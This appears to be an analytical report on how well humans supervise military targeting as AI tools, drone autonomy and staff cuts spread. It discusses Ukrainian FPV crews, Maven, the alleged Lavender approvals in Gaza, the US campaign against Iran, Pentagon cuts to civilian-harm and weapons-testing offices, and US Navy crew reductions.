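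One reported attack would clearly have broken the guidelines, had they existed then. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten drones flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to any operator, searched for targets and killed "a couple of soldiers". Small Wars Journal says that flying without a constant link was already fairly common, but letting the drones select and attack people was new. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence for the attack. If it is accurate, a Ukrainian team could choose to remove the human decision entirely, but one test does not show that this became normal practice.

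### What the points system records

Ukraine has an unusually large video record of its attacks. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, also known as ePoints, units submit video of their strikes and earn points for confirmed results. They can exchange the points for equipment. The government can use the data to compare weapons. Citing this data, Molloy reports that the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, was the most effective strike system on the battlefield in 2025.

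A system that rewards confirmed hits provides poor evidence of how closely humans supervise strikes. A pilot who sees a civilian and turns away earns no reward, because there is no hit to confirm. Video of a successful strike may show what the drone hit, but not whether the pilot had five seconds or two minutes to examine the target. It also doesn't show whether another weapon had already hit the target, as was the case in most of the sorties Jajcay's team flew.

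The incentive could also affect crews' judgment. A crew that needs points for its next batch of drones has a reason to attack a doubtful target, but it also has a reason to be careful because officials will watch the video. Awarding points for well-documented cancelled attacks might help, but crews could then invent them. It would be simpler to add the crew size, drones per pilot and time of lock-on to each video, since the Geneva Call guidelines already recommend mission logs.

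### The Russian comparison

Russia has an advantage in recruitment, but its small-drone crews do not appear to work very differently from Ukraine's, which suggests that a shortage of labour does not determine how armies fly these drones. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both sides began using FPV drones in late 2022 and that a pilot flies them by live video. Watling finds that Russia has copied Ukrainian drone tactics, and Forces News (2026) reports that it has also created a separate drone branch. Reliable figures for the size of Russian crews are hard to find, so the evidence is better for how the crews fly than for how many people they need.

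Russia was also the first to use fibre-optic FPV drones widely enough for an expert to document them, in March 2024. Russia has more soldiers than Ukraine, but both armies responded to jamming by adopting these drones, which keep a pilot connected.

Russia's legal position gives its operators little additional protection. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia accepts that humans must remain accountable for lethal force but wants each state to decide how. Under that position, the Russian army could use whatever crew size suits it.

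### Why the crews have stayed large

Ukraine's experience does not fully support either side of the dispute. Severe shortages of soldiers have not reduced most FPV crews to one overloaded supervisor, but a written minimum crew size does not seem to be the reason. The crews have stayed large because a drone without a good pilot often misses. LSE IDEAS cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success. Removing the pilot or navigator would have saved labour, but the crew would have hit fewer targets.

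This protection will last only as long as people improve the results, and the companies are open about wanting to replace them. Ukraine's Arms Monitor headlined an interview with Swarmer "Our Goal Is to Replace All UAV Operators", and The Air Current says the company's immediate aim is to let each operator control several drones to make the most of limited manpower. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said in April that AI can "automate parts of the kill chain" and shorten the time between finding and attacking a target, according to Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026).

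Doubling the personnel budget would relieve few of the pressures behind this quickly. Jamming would continue, Russia would still hunt pilots, and replacements would still need months of practice after a five-week course to become proficient. Higher pay might help a little, but it would not end the shortage, because Ukraine's basic problem is that it cannot find enough soldiers.

Drones with human pilots are still cheaper. Sine Engineering's chief executive estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a night FPV drone with a pilot and automatic last-stage guidance. For seven million drones, the difference would be $9 billion to $16 billion. The company also argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on difficult missions. It would need to replace only about three or four to cost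 less per mission, even before counting the reduced need for pilots. If independent tests confirm that it can do this on ordinary missions, Ukraine will have financial and manpower reasons to remove the pilot, and the only barrier will be an unclear rule.

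## Smaller targeting staffs approving more strikes

Ukrainian drone crews have stayed large because a drone without a good pilot often misses. Commanders can shorten target reviews at headquarters, however, without seeing their results get worse. A guided bomb will usually hit its assigned building whether the approving officer spent two hours or 20 seconds on the evidence. If it was the wrong building, the force may not find out for weeks, or ever. Software now lets small staffs approve far more strikes, so the relevant measure is the number of targets per reviewer.

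### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about targeting staff concerns the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Maven combines data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets for analysts and passes strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the research centre CSET, reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that many consider the most efficient in American military history. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

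Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The study leaves out details of Maven because the military still uses it. It compares the two cells in a few sentences, without giving the number of targets, the time taken or the errors made by either.

The two staff numbers may not be comparable, because one covers people in the cell and the other could include people elsewhere who supported it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) states the claim more simply, saying that a 20-person team did in 2022 what had required a team of 2,000. Neither version counts staff at the companies behind Maven, which numbered at least 21 and perhaps as many as 70. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers asked the developers to improve it. The corps also had easy access to satellite images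 that army targeting staffs normally lack, so better data explains part of the gain.

The exercises included sorting lawful targets from unlawful ones, and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. They could show that 20 people can move requests quickly from a satellite image to an artillery unit, but they are weaker evidence that those people would notice a family in the building. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. At that accuracy, a reviewer would have had many errors to correct, though the software has probably improved since.

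Speed seems to have mattered more than staff costs. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged it by how efficiently the corps could target. Formal approval also remained in place, since Maven sends each request to someone with the authority to grant it.

### How much time each target gets

Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. A commander who had to confirm every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. Dismissing an obvious mistake may take only a moment, which would leave slightly more time for the difficult cases.

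The average time available to review each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each can spend reviewing, divided by the number of targets. A headquarters with ten reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on the task, for example, would have 60 hours of review time a day to divide among its targets.

| Targets per day | Time per target with one reviewer | Time for each of two reviewers |
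|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 300 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3,000 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |

Reviewers may need less time if the software has already collected the evidence. An officer who once spent 90 minutes finding pictures and reports, and 30 minutes thinking about them, could skip the search without making a worse decision. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) that his staff often left information unused because "we didn't have the number of analysts". Software that finds such information could improve a review. In the example, however, the time saved is used up at 120 targets a day, and any further increase reduces the time for thinking.

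A commander who personally approves 300 strikes in a 12-hour day has at most 144 seconds for each, and hiring more analysts to prepare the files does not change that limit. The force can delegate approval to lower-ranking officers, but they bring less of the experience that the rule was meant to provide.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed allegation of nominal approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Four of them said it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

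Before the war, according to these officers, Israel attacked only senior commanders in their homes, after a long process of confirming who they were and where they lived. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army allowed strikes at home on any member of Hamas's military wing. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 percent correct. The army then let officers adopt the selections without examining the underlying intelligence.

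An officer identified as B. described spending 20 seconds on each target and checking "dozens" a day. The check was meant to confirm that the target was a man, since the army assumed that Lavender had made a mistake if it marked a woman. A separate assessment of harm to bystanders followed. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check fits the definition of nominal supervision almost exactly, because it would pass every man whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

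If the 10 percent error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. A sample of 300 would give a margin of roughly three percentage points either way, which is precise enough for a rough estimate. The bigger problem is that the army reportedly changed the score needed to become a target. B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that a looser definition brought in police and civil defence workers. The error rate was probably higher on those days than in the original sample.

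Errors this common also make the short checks harder to excuse. In the simulator studies, overtrust was a problem partly because bad proposals were rare. But an officer who approved 50 of Lavender's targets a day would have seen about five wrong ones, and a serious check would often have caught them.

B.'s own workload of "dozens" of targets did not by itself require such haste either. Reviewing 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, while six hours of reviewing would have allowed six minutes for each. Other duties may have filled the rest of the day.

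Staffing becomes a real constraint only if a proper check takes much longer than half an hour. A hundred reviewers working six hours a day could spend half an hour on each of 37,000 people in about a month. If each check took a reviewer a whole day, the same staff would need just over a year. One of the officers defended the shortcut by saying that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in junior militants. Another said the army used unguided bombs on them because guided ones were expensive and scarce.

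Manpower played a part in these accounts, but a smaller one than the decisions of the army and its commanders. The army chose to treat tens of thousands of junior members as targets, and commanders then demanded more targets. B. recalled superiors shouting for new ones. Doubling the number of analysts would have helped only if those commanders had let them spend more time on each target.

### The Israeli military's account

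Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects as "completely false" the claims that its software selects targets autonomously and that it uses the software unlawfully. Under the rules it describes, a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the likely harm to civilians. The IDF's account, last updated in October 2026, does not give a minimum review time or minimum number of analysts.

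The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli officer at Tel Aviv University. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained the footage, the officer described software that compared people with known militants and ranked the results. The lecture concerned an operation in 2021, so the software may not have been Lavender, but the military had evidently used software of this kind.

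Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. In both, software examines the data first, but they differ on how carefully a person checked afterwards. The IDF's statements mostly describe what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. An army can have a sound procedure that its staff ignore for several weeks, particularly if senior officers have told them the software is good enough.

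RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used these tools more for speed than accuracy, and that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The testimony of six officers with direct experience is substantial evidence, especially because some of them defended the practice. The 20-second figure is less certain because it comes from one or two people describing their own work, which may not have been typical. Records of when each file was opened and approved would show how long approvals took, if the IDF kept and released them.

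In both accounts, strikes required formal approval throughout. If the officers are right, the army weakened that approval by an internal decision that needed no permission from a court or parliament.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven had helped American forces strike "13,000 targets in 38 days". That averages 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. Ten reviewers, each working six hours a day, could have given each target about ten and a half minutes.

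That is not an estimate of the actual review time, because a published count of the reviewers is hard to find. At the opening rate of 1,000 strikes in a day, about 333 reviewers working six hours each could have spent two hours on every target. Planners can also study fixed sites long before a war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, many of which were probably on file before the war.

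Official statements about speed are more worrying, though also vague. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the technology had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and contrasted this with Iraq and Afghanistan, where "scaling operations meant scaling people". If those seconds include a person's review, the review can hardly be serious, but if they cover only searching and sorting data, the officer may have as long as before to review a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, made a similar claim but added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

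It is also unclear which AI models did what. DefenseScoop cites reports that the campaign used Maven and Anthropic's Claude. Stanley later credited xAI's Grok, which runs inside Maven, with helping forces hit 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Stanley made this statement to support the government's attempt to end a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI. Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok. The number of strikes is credible, but a court filing meant to show that Grok is indispensable is not good evidence of how much it contributed.

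Critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran, while the White House insists that every target was legitimate. The dispute centers on a deadly strike on a school in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the cause of an error cannot be inferred from the error alone. American forces hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, both before Maven existed. To blame thin supervision, investigators would need to know how long someone examined the Minab target, what the target file contained and whether anyone had raised a doubt.

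The campaign therefore shows that AI-assisted staffs can sustain hundreds of strikes a day with formal human approval, but not that the approval was nominal. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that approval might not be enough to ensure human control. They were right to distinguish approval from control, and the Pentagon could answer them by publishing review times. Officials mostly cited tempo as their reason for using AI, although Stanley's remark about scaling people suggests that they also valued needing fewer staff.

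### From approving strikes to monitoring them

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing an internal document, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine. According to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of the report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the military may move to systems in which AI initiates them. The summary cites the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI as reasons. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the changes to years of study and lessons from experience.

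The sources word the human role differently. Sputnik's Chinese text says that AI would act under human "control". *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a commentary on a technology company's blog, dates the approval to April and quotes the English as "with human monitoring". "Monitoring" is weaker than "control" and is probably the original wording, since Sputnik was translating.

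Letting AI initiate strikes while people only monitor them would reverse what happens when a staff runs out of time. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers can properly check 300. If every strike needs approval, strikes on the other 700 go ahead only if someone approves them carelessly, but if AI initiates the strikes, they go ahead unless someone stops them.

As reported, the doctrine describes a possible future and leaves human approval in place for now. Its stated motives are speed and competition, not cost. The same revision cycle also made some requirements stricter. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces that the service's targeting doctrine now incorporates the joint changes and adds rules on reducing civilian harm. However, the Pentagon has been losing the specialists who would help carry out those rules.

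The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would bring software like Maven under the standard of appropriate human judgment. Reviewers could still be given too little time to assess each target unless the revised directive also set a minimum review time.

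### What Hegseth and the commanders disagree about

SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* contrasts Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's remarks on AI with more cautious ones from some senior officers. In January 2026 Hegseth said he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, later told a conference in Florida that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. Asked about Bradley's remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official stressed tools that help troops identify and strike targets faster.

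The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported. Bradley could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided that people were confident it would direct violence only where they intended. That condition requires reliable software, but it does not require a person to examine every target. Hegseth defends human decisions in principle but opposes limits that go beyond the law, and CNN notes that the law does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process a force may use AI.

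Bradley's caution could still preserve time for human review, since a commander who doubts the software will want people to check it. But this safeguard weakens as people come to trust the software. B. said the Israeli checks shrank to a few seconds after Lavender had proved right most of the time.

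## Cuts to civilian harm and weapons-testing staff

An officer who approves a strike relies on people outside the targeting cell to find out who lives near the target, look for mistakes in the reasoning behind the attack, and test whether the weapon works in combat conditions. Without them, an officer with plenty of time for each target may still lack the information that Horowitz and Scharre's test requires. In 2025 the Pentagon removed most of the staff from two offices that do this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Federal law required the Pentagon to have both offices at the time and still does.

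### What the civilian harm staff did

In 2018 Congress ordered the Pentagon to adopt a policy on civilian casualties and put a senior civilian official in charge of it. In 2022, after press reports of mistaken airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the department released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which listed 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The defence act for fiscal 2023 then required the defence secretary to establish and operate the Center. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, the policy Congress had ordered in 2018. The fullest public account of the programme is an evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog.

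*Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes the staff's daily work. Just Security published it, and its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which campaigns for the programme. Before a strike, analysts at the regional commands mapped where people lived and which buildings and services they depended on. A commander could then foresee, for example, that bombing a power station would also cut power to a hospital. Red teams, whose job is to challenge a plan's assumptions, looked for signs that the staff had misidentified a target. Lieutenant General Said recommended a similar remedy after the Kabul strike.

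After a strike, assessment cells collected reports of civilian deaths, checked whether American forces had caused them and looked for lessons. The Army was building a database to hold these records in a standard form. The Center taught courses and gave expert help, so each command did not need all the expertise itself.

Even at full strength, the programme did not define how certain an officer must be before declaring that a target has been positively identified. The Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not set this standard. The Joint Staff replied that the plan required it only to standardise the terms for levels of certainty.

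### How the programme shrank without a decision

By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people to work on civilian harm, according to CIVIC's research. About a tenth of them remain. The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to its unreleased annual report, described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The team at Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, shrank from ten people to one.

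The cuts began in February 2025, when the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth options for abolishing the Center or greatly reducing it. The Army also wanted to cancel the action plan and the instruction. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center.

Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026, but much of the department had acted as if he had. One command had cut most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and the committee of senior officials that ran the programme stopped meeting.

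The instruction remained in force and nobody formally waived it, although the committee had earlier granted small waivers, such as excusing two commands from assessing how allies protect civilians. A subordinate who expects a rule to be dropped can stop preparing to follow it, leaving no waiver in the public record for Congress to question.

The programme had problems before the cuts. The Inspector General found that 14 parts of the department had struggled to hire and train qualified people, and that the committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Users who tested the database found it unusable. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed more than half of the plan's 11 objectives, but some actions would probably have missed the September deadline even without the cuts.

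### A smaller office for testing weapons

Congress created the operational testing office in 1983 after serious failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary.

The independent weapons-testing office could be the last outside check on the workload of people who operate autonomous weapons. A military service that wants a drone quickly has little reason to test it with one tired operator controlling ten vehicles, but an independent tester can ask for that test. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill would write the office's role in testing these weapons into law.

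On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave contracting officers a week to end the office's contractor support and put its senior civilian leaders on leave.

Counts of the earlier staff differ. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the number at 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Depending on the count used, the reduction to 30 was a cut of 63 to 76 percent.

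The office later regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit that Congress requested, lists authorised civilian posts by area, which total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The cyber team went from ten posts to five and then up to nine, but the land warfare team went from 19 to four and then to only five. The land warfare team would presumably be responsible for many of the small drones that the Pentagon is buying for ground troops.

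The office also cut its list of programmes to oversee from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cuts, reports in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office dropped the Army's new rifle from the list. Even with the shorter list, the average number of programmes per post rose from about three to nearly four, based on the figures in GAO's table, and would have been almost six with 30 posts.

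These averages understate the problem because testers have different expertise. The office's staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One gap in expertise is electronic warfare, which includes jamming that can prevent a drone's operator from stopping an attack.

Some weapons largely avoid the office by going through the middle tier of acquisition, a Pentagon purchasing route meant to get new equipment to troops sooner. As of February 2026, only 15 of about 110 programmes on this route were on the office's list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires. A service buying AI-guided drones in a hurry would have a strong reason to use the route.

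### A duty to have an office and no duty to staff it

Both sets of cuts left the legal duties in place. In his memo, Hegseth told the testing office to keep performing its "core statutory function". The law lists nine purposes for the Center, and Instruction 3000.17 still assigns work to commands that no longer have the staff to do it.

The Inspector General and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, disagree about whether this complies with the law. Colby argued in December 2025 that the department met the requirement to operate a Center because the Center still had full-time staff. He also thought that appointing a senior official satisfied the 2018 law. The Inspector General answered that the law requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy and the Center to carry out specific tasks. Both duties require people who are able to do them. The database, for instance, was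 meant to support three of the Center's nine purposes.

The Inspector General's reading of the law is better, since Congress would hardly have listed nine purposes for an office that only had to exist. But Colby's reading shows how little the law protects the staff. The law sets no minimum number of posts, such as 35, that anyone could check, so the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether nine people are enough.

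The law has kept the Center open, because only Congress can abolish it and Congress did not repeal the law when the Pentagon asked. But the law set no minimum staffing level, and it saved only nine of 40 jobs. The senior committee, the database and the Army's red-team courses, which rested on policy alone, all stopped.

Congress also tried to protect the testing office's budget. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request a budget "sufficient" for the director's duties. Lawmakers also defended the office in a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law. The statement was not legally binding, as Capaccio noted for Bloomberg, but Congress provided $336.1 million. The administration then requested $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. "Sufficient" has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the directive on autonomous weapons, because the official who wants the cut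 also decides what is sufficient.

In August 2026 members of both armed services committees sent Hegseth a letter with 26 questions about the cuts. They complained that the Pentagon had supplied neither a justification nor the analysis that Congress had required, and that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). At a hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

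Auditors and inspectors cannot make the Pentagon hire anyone, though they can embarrass it. The Inspector General recommended a plan for complying with both civilian harm laws. Colby declined to write one, so the recommendation remained unresolved when the report came out. No court ruling on either set of cuts is easy to find. American courts normally require a plaintiff to show a direct injury, which would be difficult for a member of Congress or someone a future strike might harm.

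Congress's main remaining tool is its power over spending, and the latest results are mixed. For 2026 it provided $11.6 million for civilian harm work under the label "conflict operations analysis", according to CIVIC, which could not establish whether the Pentagon had spent the money on that work. The 2027 budget request appears to contain no money for the programme. *H. R. 8800* (2026), the House of Representatives' version of the 2027 defence act, has a section on deputy directors for the testing office, posts that the reorganisation eliminated. But neither the defence act nor the spending bill for 2027 had passed by 3 September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and no final text of either is easy to find as of early December.

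### Whether the Pentagon needed the money

Hegseth promised in his memo that cuts to the testing office would save "more than $300 million per year." That figure is hard to reconcile with the office's account, which was $348.7 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Pentagon's budget table *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (Department of War, 2026). Saving $300 million would have left less than $50 million. Even the 2027 request is only about $236 million below the 2025 amount. Hegseth may have included costs from other accounts, but a former senior official told DefenseScoop that the memo didn't explain the savings figure or the choice of exactly 30 civilians.

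Salaries can account for only a small part of the saving. Eliminating 96 posts, the highest estimate, would save $14.4 million a year at the $150,000 per person assumed earlier. Most of the rest would have to come from contractors and test work.

The department was not short of money for weapons. It requested $344 billion for research, development and testing in 2027, up from $210 billion in 2026. The testing office's share of that budget would fall from about 16 cents in every $100 to about three cents. The savings from cutting the office would cover less than 0.2 percent of the increase.

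The civilian harm programme was cheaper still. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that it needed $72.8 million to carry out the plan, less than the price of two fully equipped Reapers. The estimate equals about 0.005% of the $1.5 trillion defence request for 2027.

Department-wide staff reductions do not explain the cuts either. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly 10 percent of the total, according to the Military Officers Association of America's *Pentagon Failed to Assess Impact of Cuts to Civilian Workforce, Watchdog Finds*. At that rate the Center would have kept 36 of its 40 people. The wider reductions raise a similar legal problem, though, because the law requires the Pentagon to analyse the effects before reducing its civilian workforce. MeriTalk reports that GAO found some parts of the department had not consistently done so.

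The cuts therefore appear to result mainly from a political choice. Leaders who only wanted to save money could have shrunk the Center without asking Congress to abolish it. Colby wrote that the Center and the policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". A larger personnel budget would probably not have saved these posts, because the people in charge thought many of them were unnecessary.

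### The case for the cuts

The best argument for reducing the testing office is speed. A new drone may be obsolete within months, and soldiers can die while a useful one waits for approval. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials accepted that the cuts could get weapons into service faster but worried about losing independent oversight. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

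Hegseth also argued that the central office duplicates work. It may repeat some, since the armed services have their own testers. But the office exists to provide an independent judgement, and a service that has spent years promoting a weapon is unlikely to judge it impartially. A smaller office could still do this well if it concentrated on the riskiest weapons and the services could not choose which tests it saw. The large number of fast-track programmes outside its oversight suggests that the services can still choose.

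Defenders of the cuts to civilian harm staff can say that commanders already have to obey the law of war and have lawyers to advise them. The Joint Staff told the Inspector General that the department already complied with federal law on civilian harm, and described the plan as expanding and strengthening that work. On this view, cutting the programme removes only measures beyond what the law requires.

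However, the law requires only feasible precautions, so a commander without an analyst to map the area can comply in good faith while knowing less about who will die. The Center also duplicated little of the commands' work, since it existed partly to spare them from building the same expertise. The Pentagon cut the Center and the command teams together, so neither could make up for the loss of the other.

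Software might make up for some of the lost staff. The Center built an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. At that rate, one person could produce as many assessments as 33 did before, and nine people could produce far more than the original 40. A defence official also told The Intercept that a related tool in Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". But the exercise figure measures speed, not how many schools or families the assessments missed. The assistant also summarises existing data, and commanders can still ignore the assessments it helps produce.

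### Whether the cuts led to more civilian deaths

The evidence that the cuts caused civilian deaths is much weaker than the evidence that they left the Pentagon less able to investigate them.

The most prominent case is the American strike that hit a school in Minab in February 2026, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. CIVIC argues that commands without analysts of the civilian environment are more likely to use old or incomplete data, which raises the risk of such errors. This is plausible, and military officials gave the Inspector General a similar warning about reduced staff. But nobody has published evidence that a full team would have reviewed the Minab target, recognised the school and persuaded the commander to cancel the strike. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center.

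It is also hard to tell from casualty totals whether the cuts led to more civilian deaths. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths, recorded reports of at least 224 civilians killed in 52 days of American strikes on Yemen in spring 2025, as many as in the previous 23 years. The programme was already shrinking, but the United States was also attacking much more intensively, which would probably have killed more civilians even if every post had been filled.

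A fair test would compare deaths per strike, for similar targets, before and after the cuts. The Pentagon is poorly prepared to make that comparison. It refused a 2024 GAO recommendation to set goals and measures for the plan's effects. As a result, neither the programme's defenders nor its critics can easily prove whether it saved lives.

There is even less evidence that cuts to the testing office have caused harm. GAO's warnings about undetected flaws rest largely on interviews with the remaining staff, who know the work but would also benefit from having more colleagues. No failed weapon or wrongful attack has yet been publicly linked to the cuts. Such a link may take years to appear because many of the affected weapons have not reached combat.

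The loss of investigators had effects within months. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command told senators that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, according to The Intercept (2026). American forces had by then used 13,629 munitions, and he knew of one active investigation. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports, and that only the Minab strike matched an American attack. Just Security puts the number of reported strikes on hospitals and schools at nearly 40. One team reviewing them in turn for 48 hours without a break would have had little more than an hour for each.

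Southern Command had a similar problem after the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian deaths there, it learned that the command had no procedure for receiving it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center, which had nine people left.

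## US Navy crew reductions and the 2017 collisions

The US Navy's cuts to ship crews in the early 2000s are old enough to judge, while the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian harm and testing offices are too recent for their full effects to be known. The Navy reduced crews to save money and kept its rules on training and safe navigation in force. In the summer of 2017, two of its destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died.

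### How the Navy calculated a smaller crew

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) describes the four steps the Navy uses to size a crew. Analysts measure the hours of work a ship needs at sea, and a computer model converts those hours into a required number of sailors. Officials then decide how many of the required posts they can pay for, and a personnel office assigns as many sailors as it has available.

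In October 2001, the Navy began an initiative called optimal manning. It first tested, on one cruiser and one destroyer, whether technology and a different division of duties could reduce the work. It merged several watch jobs into one and removed the port and starboard lookouts in ordinary conditions at sea. In 2004, it extended the changes to other ships. Some evidence supported these cuts, but the Navy had counted only work at sea. Crews on the 11 ships that GAO visited thought their work in port was growing, partly because they had to guard against terrorist attacks and do repairs that workshops on shore used to do.

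The Navy made other cuts without reducing the work. In February 2002 it changed the model's assumptions, raising the standard working week from 67 hours to 70 and lowering the allowance for fatigue and other delays from 20 percent to between 2 and 8 percent. It also halved the allowance for fetching and putting away tools and manuals.

Suppose a ship has 10,000 hours of basic work a week. A 20 percent allowance for delays raises that to 12,000 hours, which takes 179 sailors working 67 hours each. With a 5 percent allowance and a 70-hour week, the same basic work comes to 10,500 hours and takes 150 sailors, 29 fewer.

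Navy officials told GAO that they changed the assumptions to bring the required crews down to the number of positions they were already funding. They argued that ships had always managed with fewer sailors than the model required. That would justify the change if the model had overestimated the sailors needed, but the study they cited covered only one ship and warned against using it to lengthen the workweek on others. Navy auditors objected in 2005. The Navy replied that it had requested money for a proper study, but in 2010 GAO found no evidence that anyone had done one.

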